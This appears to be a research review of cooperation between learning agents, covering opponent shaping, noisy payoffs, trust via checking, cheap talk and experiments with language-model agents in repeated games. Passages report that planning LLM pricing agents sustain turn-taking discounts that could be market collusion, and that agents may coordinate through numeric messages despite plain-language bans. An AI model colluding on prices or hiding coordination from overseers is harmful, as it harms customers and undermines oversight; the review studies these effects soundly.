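*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes what three methods for shaping a partner's learning require. LOLA works well when it has access to the partner's parameters or to the exact gradients of its learning objective, which a competitor's agent is unlikely to provide. It did much worse when it had to estimate them from the partner's behaviour. Model-Free Opponent Shaping treats a partner's whole training run as one long game and tries to maximise its own reward over many such runs, so it needs a partner that it can repeatedly reset to the start of training. LOQA assumes that the partner is a Q-learner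 and tries to change the partner's action values. Its developers had shown it working only against copies of itself.

Zhou and colleagues propose a simpler method, which gives an agent extra reward for returning good or bad treatment. They call such agents Reciprocators. A Reciprocator first estimates how much the partner's action raised or lowered its own expected total reward, compared with the average over what the partner might have done. It estimates its influence on the partner in the same way. It then keeps a running balance:

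new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner.

In each round, the agent's extra reward is the old balance multiplied by the agent's current influence on its partner. The agent earns extra by hurting the partner when the balance is negative and by helping the partner when it is positive.

Suppose each agent in the running example cooperates half the time, and count only immediate payoffs. The Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, so the partner's influence is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of an average of 3, so the Reciprocator's influence is +2. The balance falls from 0 to −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If the partner cooperates in the next round and the Reciprocator defects, the Reciprocator's influence is −1.5 and it earns an extra reward of −3.5 × −1.5 = 5.25. Cooperating would instead lower its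 reward by 5.25. After one retaliation the balance returns to 0, so the Reciprocator has no further reason to punish.

Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in the prisoner's dilemma and in a game where two agents collect coins and taking the other agent's coin reduces that agent's reward by 2. They report that Reciprocators led ordinary self-interested learners to cooperate and resisted exploitation by opponent-shaping agents. The method does not need access to the partner's learning algorithm, but it assumes that each agent sees the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards, which two competing companies would be unlikely to share.

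Both test games pay fixed amounts, although the coins appear at random, so they don't show how Reciprocators handle payoff noise. The balance uses estimated averages rather than the latest reward, which offers some protection. But noisy rewards make those estimates less accurate, and errors in the same direction add up. If nothing offset it, an error of −0.05 a round would look like a full betrayal after 70 rounds.

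### Agents unsure whether their interests align

Agents may also be uncertain whether cooperating is worthwhile. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a game in which two players have four coins each and decide whether to invest them. The game multiplies the invested coins by f and splits the result equally. Investing four coins therefore returns 2f coins to the investor, so a player gains from investing only if f is above 2. The pair gains whenever f is above 1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when f is between 1 and 2.

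Ten agents took turns playing in pairs. Each pair played 200 rounds with a value of f between 0.5 and 3.5. The agents used deep Q-networks, which replace the Q-learner's table with a small neural network. In the noisy version, each agent saw f plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Unlike payoff noise, this error affects what an agent sees before it acts. When f is 1.5, an agent sees a number below 1 about 40% of the time and a number above 2 equally often.

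The researchers tried two remedies. One gave each agent a good or bad reputation that its partner could see. An agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners in good standing and defecting on the others. The other remedy based 90% of an agent's reward on what it would have earned against a copy of itself. The table shows how often agents cooperated:

| f | No noise | Noise | Noise and reputation | Noise and self-play reward | Noise and both | Self-interested benchmark |
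|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 31% | 30% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 36% | 37% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 45% | 49% | 40% |
| 3.5 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 77% |

The last column is calculated, not measured in the experiment. Because training values were spread evenly around 2, a self-interested agent does best by cooperating whenever it sees a number above 2. The column shows how often that happens.

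At an f of 3.5, where cooperating is best for each agent whatever its partner does, noise reduced cooperation from 98% to 40%. Uncertainty alone explains a fall to 77%. The rest of the fall is a failure to learn, which the self-play reward almost exactly offset. The fall at an f of 1.5 is harder to interpret, because self-interested agents should not have cooperated there even without noise. The agents did not see past moves, so they could not sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the network may have carried over what it learned in games with higher f. Table-based Q-learners without noise did learn to defect at 1.5.

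Both remedies also increased cooperation when f was 0.5, where investing makes the pair worse off. The reputation system also requires whoever runs it to know whether the true f is below 1, which the agents do not know, because it leaves reputations unchanged in that case.

Orzan and colleagues also added agents that always followed the reputation rule. When these made up 90% of the group and agents had no self-play reward, cooperation reached 98% at 1.5 but also 45% at 0.5. Adding the self-play reward reduced cooperation at 0.5 to 13%, but also reduced it at 1.5 to 81%.

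### Partners that no learner can handle

Even an agent that knows the payoffs exactly cannot learn to cooperate with every partner. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob. Each can choose a first or second option, and Alice earns 2 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. Bob also has a third, safe option that gives Alice 1 whatever she does. He has settled on one of the first two options, and if Alice ever picks the other, he takes the safe option forever. Alice can't find out which option he settled on without risking a permanent loss. Her best plan is to guess, which earns 1.5 on average instead of the 2 she would earn by choosing correctly.

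Ruling out partners that never forgive does not solve the problem. Suppose that whenever Alice commits to one action for good, her long-run average payoff is the same whatever happened earlier. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that, for some games, every learning algorithm still has a partner of this kind against which it does worse than the best fixed action. In their example, the players earn 1 if they choose the same one of N options and 0 otherwise. The expected shortfall can be made as close as desired to

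½ × ((N − 2)/N)²,

which is about 0.06 with three options, 0.32 with ten and nearly 0.5 with very many.

Bob does this by repeatedly increasing how long Alice must stick to an action before he responds. If she eventually settles on one action, it may be a bad choice. If she keeps exploring, she never sticks to an action long enough to learn what it would earn.

Loftin and Oliehoek avoid this result by assuming that the partner is flexible, meaning that after a fixed trial period, an action's average payoff is a good guide to its long-run value, regardless of earlier play. With a flexible partner, an existing method called the strategic experts algorithm can do as well in the long run as the best of the strategies it compares. Another algorithm allows the trial period to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played.

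Many ordinary learners are not flexible. Fictitious play, which responds to the average of all its partner's past moves, can need more than 1,000 rounds of new behaviour to outweigh 1,000 rounds of old behaviour. Tit for tat is flexible when the choice is between always cooperating and always defecting, because it cooperates again after its partner cooperates once. The one-round grim trigger is not flexible, although it also looks back only one round. Once it defects, its own last move makes it defect again, however much its partner cooperates.

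## Testing language-model agents in repeated games

An unlucky reward lowers a Q-learner's estimate of the value of cooperating. A language-model agent stores no such estimate and receives each new result only as another line in a transcript. If both agents cooperate in a round and it earns nothing, it could infer either that it was unlucky or that cooperating is not worthwhile. Designers have no update formula to predict which it will infer, so they can find out only by testing the agent.

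Such an agent also has no memory beyond the transcript. It starts each new game with the habits it acquired in training, which differ widely between models. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 one-round scenarios about dangers such as arms races and election manipulation, pairing each model with a copy of itself. In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, both copies cooperated 98% of the time for Claude 4.5 Opus and 2% of the time for Grok 4.1 Fast. The average was 47%.

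### Three ways to choose a move

Kang compared three decision rules for repeated games, all using Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Each rule received the same description of the game, record of moves and list of strategies the partner might be following.

The direct rule asks for the next move, with the model's usual step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Under the predict-and-respond rule, the model predicts its partner's next move, then picks the move that would be best for itself in this round given that prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that picks correctly always defects.

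Under the planning rule, which Kang calls posterior-sampling best response, the model picks one strategy from the menu as its guess about the partner, favouring strategies that fit the record. A conventional program then simulates how each of the agent's candidate strategies would do against that partner in later rounds, and plays the next move of the best one. If the agent does not know the payoffs, the program also draws a guess about the payoff table.

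The planning rule therefore separates two kinds of evidence that a Q-learner combines into one number. The agent uses its partner's moves to update its guess about the partner, and its own rewards to update its guess about the payoffs. Suppose an agent thinks the average payoff for mutual cooperation is equally likely to be 3 or 2, the true average is 3, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A reward of 1 lowers the agent's probability that the average is 3 from 50% to about 41%, but it does not change the agent's opinion of its partner, because the agent saw the partner cooperate.

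### What the convergence theorem requires

Kang's proof that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium applies to agents using the planning rule. For any small margin ε, play almost surely reaches a round after which its probable course stays within ε of that of an approximate equilibrium. In that equilibrium, no agent could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

An agent that plans against a single guess will sometimes guess wrong, so the proof has to limit what this costs. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to each strategy on the menu, and scale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. Compared with the best plan given the same beliefs, the agent loses at most

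1 − (sum of all the p²),

which is the probability that two independent guesses would differ. If the agent gives one strategy 90% and another 10%, the loss is at most 0.18 a round. At 99% and 1% it is at most 0.02, so the loss disappears as the agent becomes more certain.

When payoffs are random and unknown, the limit on the agent's loss per round becomes 2a + 4b, where a is the probability the agent still gives to strategies that would change its best plan, and b is the probability it still gives to payoff tables that would do so. If both are 5%, the agent could lose as much as 0.3 per round, so the limit is useful only once the agent has learned a good deal.

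The theorem has demanding conditions. Each agent must initially give some probability to its partner's actual strategy and to the actual payoff table. The evidence must eventually rule out any alternatives under which the agent should play differently, and the agent must know what kind of noise it faces. It must also carry out its chosen plan, whereas the agents in Kang's experiments chose a new plan every round. A further condition excludes some games, such as rock–paper–scissors, but not the prisoner's dilemma.

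The condition on the partner's strategy is strict when the partner is also learning, because its strategy then includes its whole way of learning. A short menu of simple rules contains that strategy only if the partner happens to behave like one of those rules. Kang argues that agents can tell apart the strategies on the menus in the experiments, because each is deterministic and predicts different moves, but the partner's actual strategy may still not be on the menu.

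Learning the payoffs has a similar difficulty. An agent can't be sure that defecting is a mistake unless it knows what defecting on a cooperator would earn, and it never learns this if it always cooperates.

Kang also proves that agents using the predict-and-respond rule end up in an equilibrium of the single-round game if they learn to predict each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Neither result establishes how many rounds convergence takes.

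### The experiment with noisy payoffs

To test these predictions, Kang had two copies of the model play five repeated games, with 20 runs for each game and rule. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator received 5, and the cooperator lost 5. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game when δ is at least 0.4, so a continuation probability of 0.75 is enough.

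The other games were these:

- **Battle of the sexes:** two players want to make the same choice but have different favourites.
- **Promotions:** two sellers decide when to offer discounts.
- **Helper and recipient:** a helper decides whether to support someone who can work or shirk.
- **Product quality:** a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy.

Kang scored rounds 190 to 200 in two ways. The looser measure counts a pair of moves as a success if it belongs to an equilibrium of the single round or to the chosen cooperative equilibrium, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count in the prisoner's dilemma. The stricter measure counts only moves on a cooperative path described in the prompt.

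When the agents knew the payoffs, the predict-and-respond and planning rules scored 100% on the looser measure in every game. The direct rule did too, except in the product-quality game, where it scored 0%. On the stricter measure, the planning rule scored at least 99.5% in every game and the other two rules scored 0%.

Kang then removed the payoff table from the prompt. The agents still saw both moves after each round, but each saw only its own reward, with normally distributed noise added. The results were:

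| Game | Any equilibrium: direct | Any equilibrium: predict | Any equilibrium: plan | Cooperative path: direct | Cooperative path: predict | Cooperative path: plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 69.1% | 60.0% | 90.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
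| Product quality | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the two measures must be kept separate. All three rules scored perfectly on reaching an equilibrium, but the direct rule did so by defecting every time. The planning agents cooperated in 72.7% of the scored rounds and, if both scores come from the same runs, defected together in the rest.

Each percentage covers 220 rounds but only 20 runs, and rounds in the same run are not independent. Three runs of unbroken cooperation would produce the predict-and-respond rule's 15%. Chance could easily explain the differences between the planning rule's scores across games, but the rule's lead over the other rules is too large to be due to chance.

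Kang added noise and hid the payoff table at the same time, so either change could have caused the fall from 99.5% to 72.7% in the prisoner's dilemma.

The planning program also received a list of possible payoff tables that included the true one, which an agent in a real market would not have. For each outcome, the listed averages ran from two standard deviations below the true value to two above it, in steps of half a standard deviation. A game with two moves per player has four outcomes, so the list contained 9⁴ = 6,561 tables. Because the steps grow with the noise, more noise does not make the tables harder to tell apart. At any noise level, an agent needs about 16 observations of an outcome to separate two neighbouring values by two standard errors.

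The prompt also described the cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Kang therefore presents the earlier, noise-free result as evidence that agents can carry out a cooperative plan when they already expect their partners to follow it. The noisy version used the same kind of prompt, so it does not show that agents would find such a plan on their own.

Finally, the scores are weaker evidence of Qwen's own planning ability than they appear, because none of the three rules tested how it would play if it could reason freely about the whole game. A conventional program simulated the future rounds and updated the beliefs about payoffs. The direct rule had the model's reasoning switched off, and the predict-and-respond rule asked only about the current round.

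### Changing the units, the language or the story

In theory, multiplying the payoffs in every round by the same number should not affect players' choices, because the gain from defecting and the loss from being punished grow together. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for language models.

Researchers had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each model against a copy of itself. The prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the other. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. They also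 added a line describing each agent as either cooperative or selfish.

The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two columns show how many percentage points more the agents cooperated when the prompt called them cooperative instead of selfish:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Effect of "cooperative", scales up to 0.1 | Effect of "cooperative", scales from 0.25 |
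|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Some gap between the lowest and highest of ten rates would appear by chance. To allow for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. For every model, the real gap was larger than almost all the gaps from shuffling.

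The models changed in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary scales, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew. Averaged over all five models, cooperation varied by only 15 points, less than it did for three of them individually, so a benchmark that reports only the average would hide most of the effect.

The line about personality often had the opposite effect from what its wording suggests. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. In a story about an interrogation, being "cooperative" might mean helping the police, and therefore defecting on the other suspect. The experiment did not test this explanation, which would not account for why the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini at larger scales.

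Han and colleagues offer several other explanations, including the way models represent small decimals and differences in how companies train them, but their design cannot separate these. The comparison between languages is also flawed, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward. That wording was the same at every scale, so it does not undermine the finding that scale matters within each language.

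These results make any test of changing stakes harder to interpret. If an agent defects in a round worth 4 but cooperates in rounds worth 1, it may be responding to the temptation or merely to the larger number. Running the same game with every round worth 4 would help distinguish these explanations.

The transcripts also suggest that these agents are poor at reciprocating, which trigger strategies depend on. In all five models, an agent's own last move predicted its next one better than its partner's last move did. Qwen was less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. Pooling agents with different personality lines may explain part of this, since a mix of steady cooperators and steady defectors would show the same pattern. Han and colleagues also compared each agent's moves with four textbook strategies, including tit for tat and win-stay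 lose-shift, and most games matched none of them exactly.

The way a prompt presents a game also affects how models play. Most of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios described the consequences of each choice in words. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to the stories, the rate at which models reached the best joint outcome fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a game where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The rate hardly changed for some models and fell by 15 to 30 points for others. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection, the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, about 91% of the time.

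Across all six types of game, the models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of scenarios. Each scenario lasted a single round, so this result is weak evidence about repeated play. GPT-5.1 also wrote the scenarios and screened them for quality, although two people who classified a sample of 30 agreed with each other on 26.

### Reasoning, free-riding and prices

More reasoning can make an agent less cooperative if the agent considers only its own immediate payoff. Cobben and colleagues examined 12,255 reasoning records from four models. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points more common when the outcome was worse for the pair than it could have been, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common when the outcome was the best available. These are correlations, and a model already inclined to defect may write down arguments that justify defecting.

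Newer or more capable models do not consistently free-ride more. In the one-round prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o reached mutual cooperation 79% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 59% for GPT-5.2. But Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated more than any of them, and Cobben and colleagues found no steady relationship between models' capability and the outcomes they reached.

Kang's experiment suggests that reasoning about one round affects cooperation differently from reasoning about many. The predict-and-respond rule adds reasoning but almost never cooperates, because it considers only the current round's payoff. The planning rule also takes into account the punishment that would follow a defection, which makes cooperating the selfish choice. A finding that reasoning reduces cooperation in one-round games should not be assumed to hold in repeated games without a separate test.

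Agents that plan better can leave other people worse off. In the promotions game, the competitive outcome is for both sellers to discount at once. On the cooperative path, they take turns to discount, and if one breaks the pattern, the other starts a two-round price war. The planning agents followed this path in 100% of the scored rounds when they knew the payoffs and 75.9% when payoffs were noisy and unknown. Customers get fewer discounts when sellers take turns, so the behaviour that counts as success in the experiment could be collusion in a real market.

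Kang cites *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) among earlier studies that found collusive outcomes or prices above the competitive level. Their results depended on the wording of the prompt and on whether the agents could communicate. An overseer who tests a pricing agent with one prompt may therefore learn little about how it would behave with the prompt its owner uses.

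### A test procedure

The following procedure tests how an agent responds to payoff noise in the running example.

1. Play the game with fixed payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and then with a random amount added to each reward that averages zero. Show the payoff table both times, so that only the noise changes. Then repeat both versions with the table hidden. This separates the effect of bad luck from that of not knowing the game.

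2. Run each version with the partner's moves in the transcript and again without them. Hiding the moves does little when payoffs are fixed and known, because a reward of 0 already reveals that the partner defected. The noise must be large enough that any reward could have come from any outcome.

3. Change the partner. Use a copy of the agent, a different language model and some fixed programs, including one that cooperates except for a single defection in a chosen round. That program shows whether the agent notices a defection, punishes it and later forgives it.

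4. Reword the prompt without changing the game. Multiply the payoffs by 0.1 and by 10, swap the order of the two moves, change the language and replace the story. Do not name a cooperative strategy or tell the agent what to expect from its partner.

5. Count complete games, not rounds, when deciding how many repeats to run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 75% to 60% of games, a tester needs about 150 games in each condition. With 20 games, the difference would have to be more than 40 points if cooperation were near 50%.

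6. Add a condition with fixed payoffs and an irrelevant random number after each round, like the meaningless lotteries that Bereby-Meyer and Roth showed to people. A language model may respond to the extra text even when it has nothing to do with the game.

If noise lowers cooperation even when the payoff table is visible, the agent is reacting to luck it should ignore. If noise lowers cooperation only when the table is hidden, the agent is having trouble learning the payoffs. If irrelevant numbers lower cooperation just as much as noise does, neither explanation is reliable.

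None of the three studies covers every step, partly because they set out to answer different questions:

| Step | Kang | Han and colleagues | Cobben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise varied with the payoff table visible | No, the table was hidden too | No payoff noise | No payoff noise |
| Partner's past moves shown and hidden | Always shown | Always shown | Single rounds only |
| Different partners | Copies only | Copies only | Copies, with other models in a further test |
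| Prompt reworded | No systematic test | Scale, language and personality line | Numbers, story and order of options |
| Repeats | 20 runs per game and rule | 200 games per model and scale | Five repeats of 278 scenarios for 13 models |
| Irrelevant random information | No | No | No |

Testing agents with different partners is worth the extra effort. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of copies of the same model, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. Testing an agent only against copies of itself can therefore make it look safer to deploy among unfamiliar agents than it is.

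The full procedure is large but practical. It has 72 conditions, which combine two noise levels, two treatments of the payoff table, two treatments of the partner's moves, three partners and three wordings. At 150 games per condition, one model plays 10,800 games, slightly more than Han and colleagues ran for all five of their models. A tester with a smaller budget could start with 1,350 games, using the visible payoff table and one partner to compare fixed payoffs, noisy payoffs and irrelevant numbers under three wordings.

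## Adding communication, trust and enforceable agreements

Designers whose agents fail such tests can retrain them or reword their prompts. They can also leave the agents unchanged and alter how they interact, by letting them check each other's work, exchange messages or sign contracts.

### Checking less often

An agent with noisy rewards can check what its partner did, but this takes time and money. The first software agent, for example, might have to read the second one's test logs. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as checking a partner less. This lets them measure trust separately from cooperation, since an agent can cooperate with a partner and still check everything it does.

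In one model of trust, a player must give up some of its payoff to find out whether its partner cooperated. A tit-for-tat player checks in every round. A trusting player starts the same way, but once its partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the trusting player keeps cooperating and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat for the rest of the game. Other players exploit this by cooperating until they have earned trust and then defecting in every round.

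Perret and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat became rarer when checking a partner's moves was expensive, and the trusting strategy did best at intermediate costs. Adding the trusting and exploitative strategies raised cooperation at every cost tested.

Trust also helped when players made action errors, and in the prisoner's dilemma it raised cooperation most at an error rate of 2% to 3%. A trusting player misses most of these errors, so checking less has some of the benefits of a forgiving strategy. But when the researchers cut checking from 25% of rounds to 4%, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The players could not adjust how often they checked, and they never regained trust after losing it.

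To see how much checking is enough, suppose the payoffs in the running example are so noisy that an agent's rewards do not reveal whether its partner defected. In each round, the agent checks its partner's action with probability c. If it finds a defection, both defect for ever. Defecting once gains 2, and if the partner finds out, it costs 2 in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if

2 ≤ c × [δ/(1 − δ)] × 2, which gives c ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

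When δ is 0.9, c must be at least 0.1/0.9, so checking one round in nine is just enough. An agent that defected until its partner caught it would earn 30 on average, exactly what it would earn by cooperating. The required rate depends heavily on δ:

| δ | Share of rounds to check |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |

Below 0.5, even checking every round is not enough. The checks must also be unpredictable, because an agent that knew its partner checked every ninth round would defect in the other eight.

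The agents need to check at least one round in nine, and less favourable assumptions raise that rate. It rises to nearly one in five if a check misses 40% of defections, and to about one in three if punishment lasts only four rounds. If action errors occur in 5% of rounds, the agents need to check about one round in seven, and an error ends their cooperation after about 70 rounds on average, compared with about ten if they checked every round.

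Agents should check more often when the stake is larger, in proportion to its size. In the earlier example, 90% of rounds have a stake of 1 and 10% have a stake of 4. With δ at 0.9, the agents need to check about 9% of the low-stake rounds and 34% of the high-stake rounds. Overall, they still check one round in nine.

The calculation leaves out the checker's own incentives. An agent that is sure its partner will cooperate saves money by not checking, but if it never checks, the partner has no reason to cooperate. Perret and colleagues cite theoretical work in which players keep cooperating even though checks are costly, if they can communicate or see a random signal. A designer could also build a fixed checking rate into the agent, or its owner could pay for the checks.

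### When a message is worth believing

Economists call free, non-binding messages cheap talk. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent benefits if its partner cooperates, whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. It would therefore promise to cooperate in either case, so the promise carries no information.

Repetition can make the promise more believable. Suppose each agent chooses between grim trigger and constant defection for the whole game. With δ at 0.9, the total payoffs to the agent choosing the row are:

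| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

An agent that expects its partner to believe its promise now does best by keeping it, which earns 30 rather than 14. Each agent might still expect the other to defect, and a message can help with that. At this δ, cooperating is worthwhile if an agent thinks there is at least about a 6% chance that its partner will play grim trigger. At a δ of 0.5 it would have to be certain, so talk is least useful to agents that are barely patient enough to cooperate.

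A costly signal can show that an agent is patient. Suppose agents can pay a fee before the first round, and their partners cooperate only with those that pay. An agent with a δ of 0.9 gains 20 from being trusted, since it earns 30 instead of 10. An impatient agent that plans to defect in the first round gains only 4, because it earns 5 instead of 1 in that round and 1 in every later round either way. Only the patient agent will therefore pay a fee between 4 and 20, provided its partner can see the payment.

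Noise narrows the range of fees that a patient agent would pay but an impatient one wouldn't. In the weekly-release example, where a release fails 10% of the time when both agents test and 60% when one doesn't, false alarms reduce the patient agent's gain to about 10.5. For an impatient agent with a δ of 0.3, the chance of escaping blame raises the gain to about 4.5. The fee is also a real loss to honest agents, who have to pay at least about 4.5 to distinguish themselves.

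### Agents that talk to each other

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compares free messages with a training course. The first test of messages was a four-player stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by hunting the stag together but hunting it without the others wastes effort. Four different language models cooperated 0% of the time without messages and 96.7% of the time when each could send one word beforehand. Because the same outcome was best for all of them, each agent needed only to know that the others would try for it.

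The training course was a series of games leading up to a ten-round public goods game with punishment. In that final game, players contribute to a shared pot, which grows by a fixed multiple before they divide it, and they can pay to reduce one another's payoffs. After each game in the course, another model wrote strategic lessons that the researchers added to the players' prompts. Agents that took the full course averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than untrained agents. The lessons caused the drop, since agents that played the same games with generic lessons averaged 251.1 tokens. The early games were short prisoner's dilemmas, and in 62% of the reasoning records from the full course, agents carried pessimism from those games into the longer one.

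Communication seems to have worked better than training in these results, although the two experiments used different games. When Madmoun and Lahlou allowed messages in the public goods game, contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but payoffs fell 31%, from 184.4 to 127.5. They attribute the loss to agents exploiting and punishing those that announced cooperative plans.

That version multiplied contributions by 1.6. With a factor of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480.0. If the four players share the pot equally, a factor of 4 gives each contributor their whole stake back, so contributing does not lower a player's own payoff. Messages worked well where the agents' interests hardly conflicted, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

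In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could coordinate without words. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two other games, either once or for ten rounds. Some pairs wrote to each other in English, and others could exchange only ten numbers per round, which had no agreed meaning. In the control conditions, either the agents produced numbers without being told to communicate, or the researchers inserted random numbers.

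The agents' numbers were much less random when they were meant as messages. On a scale where 1 is completely random, decimal messages in the one-round prisoner's dilemma scored 0.39, compared with 0.96 for numbers not meant as messages. But 0 and 1 made up 82% of these decimal messages, and both appear in the game's payoff table, so the agents may have been copying the table instead of building a code.

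Sending numbers did not reliably increase cooperation. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, English messages increased cooperation when the prompt described both agents as selfish, but numbers did not. Over ten rounds, cooperation among pairs using decimal messages had a correlation of 0.49 with cooperation among pairs using English, only slightly higher than the 0.44 for silent pairs. Buscemi and colleagues mainly report cooperation in the tenth round, which the agents knew was the last, so their results give little evidence about whether messages sustain cooperation earlier in a game. Their warning that a ban on plain language may not prevent coordination is reasonable, but this experiment gives it limited support.

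### Machines that keep their word

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) introduced S#, an algorithm that exchanges messages with people and chooses among ready-made strategies. It rules out strategies that seem unlikely to meet its payoff target, then gives priority to those that fit its partner's latest proposal. It follows the chosen strategy for several rounds and adjusts the target based on the results. Its messages come from a fixed list and describe the strategy it is following.

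In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with one another and with S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both in pairs of people and in pairs of one person and S#. Pairs of S# players cooperated more than pairs of people, partly because S# usually did what it had proposed, while many people broke their word. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well if they had kept their promises and continued to cooperate once both were doing so.

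*Playing Against the Machine* brings this up to date with free conversation and a language model. Of its 234 participants, 180 played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, and 126 of those could chat with it. The remaining 54 played and chatted with other people. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The participants cooperated at these rates:

| Partner and chat | Participants' cooperation |
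|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% |

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of its games, whether or not it could chat. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the human had defected first 99.6% of the time. One conversation changed this, and later ones added almost nothing. In games against GPT-5.2, players kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if the other player did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. An agent should therefore give more weight to a conditional promise than to a threat.

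The size of the chat effect is less certain than it appears in the table. The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played at a laboratory in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the human pairs played in Birmingham. The researchers expected no difference between the two student populations, but location could account for some of the gap.

GPT-5.2's actions were always visible and free of errors. For comparison, the study reanalyses an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people played one another for the same basic payoffs. The computer misreported 10% of their choices and paid both players according to its report, which had much the same effect as action errors. People cooperated 26% of the time with no chat, 79% with a chat before the first round, and 90% with a chat before every round. The errors raised the confidence a player needed in their partner for cooperation to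 be worthwhile from 27% to 40%, ignoring the punishments that misreports would trigger.

Later conversations may help after errors because players can explain an accident or agree to start again. But the two experiments also had different kinds of partner, so comparing them doesn't show whether errors made the later conversations valuable. A test with GPT-5.2 and deliberate errors would show whether they did.

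### Signals that nobody sends

Agents can also coordinate using an outside signal, such as the date or a published random number. At a traffic light, for example, drivers stop at red because they expect the cross traffic to go, so following the signal is in their own interest. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a shared signal doesn't help agents cooperate, because defecting gives each of them a higher payoff whatever the signal shows.

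In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) gave a common signal to as many as 64 learning agents that shared a simulated fishery. The signal was a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, unrelated to the fish. Apart from this signal, each agent could observe only its own past actions and rewards. With it, the agents learned to take turns and let the stock recover, which raised their combined earnings by 258% on average.

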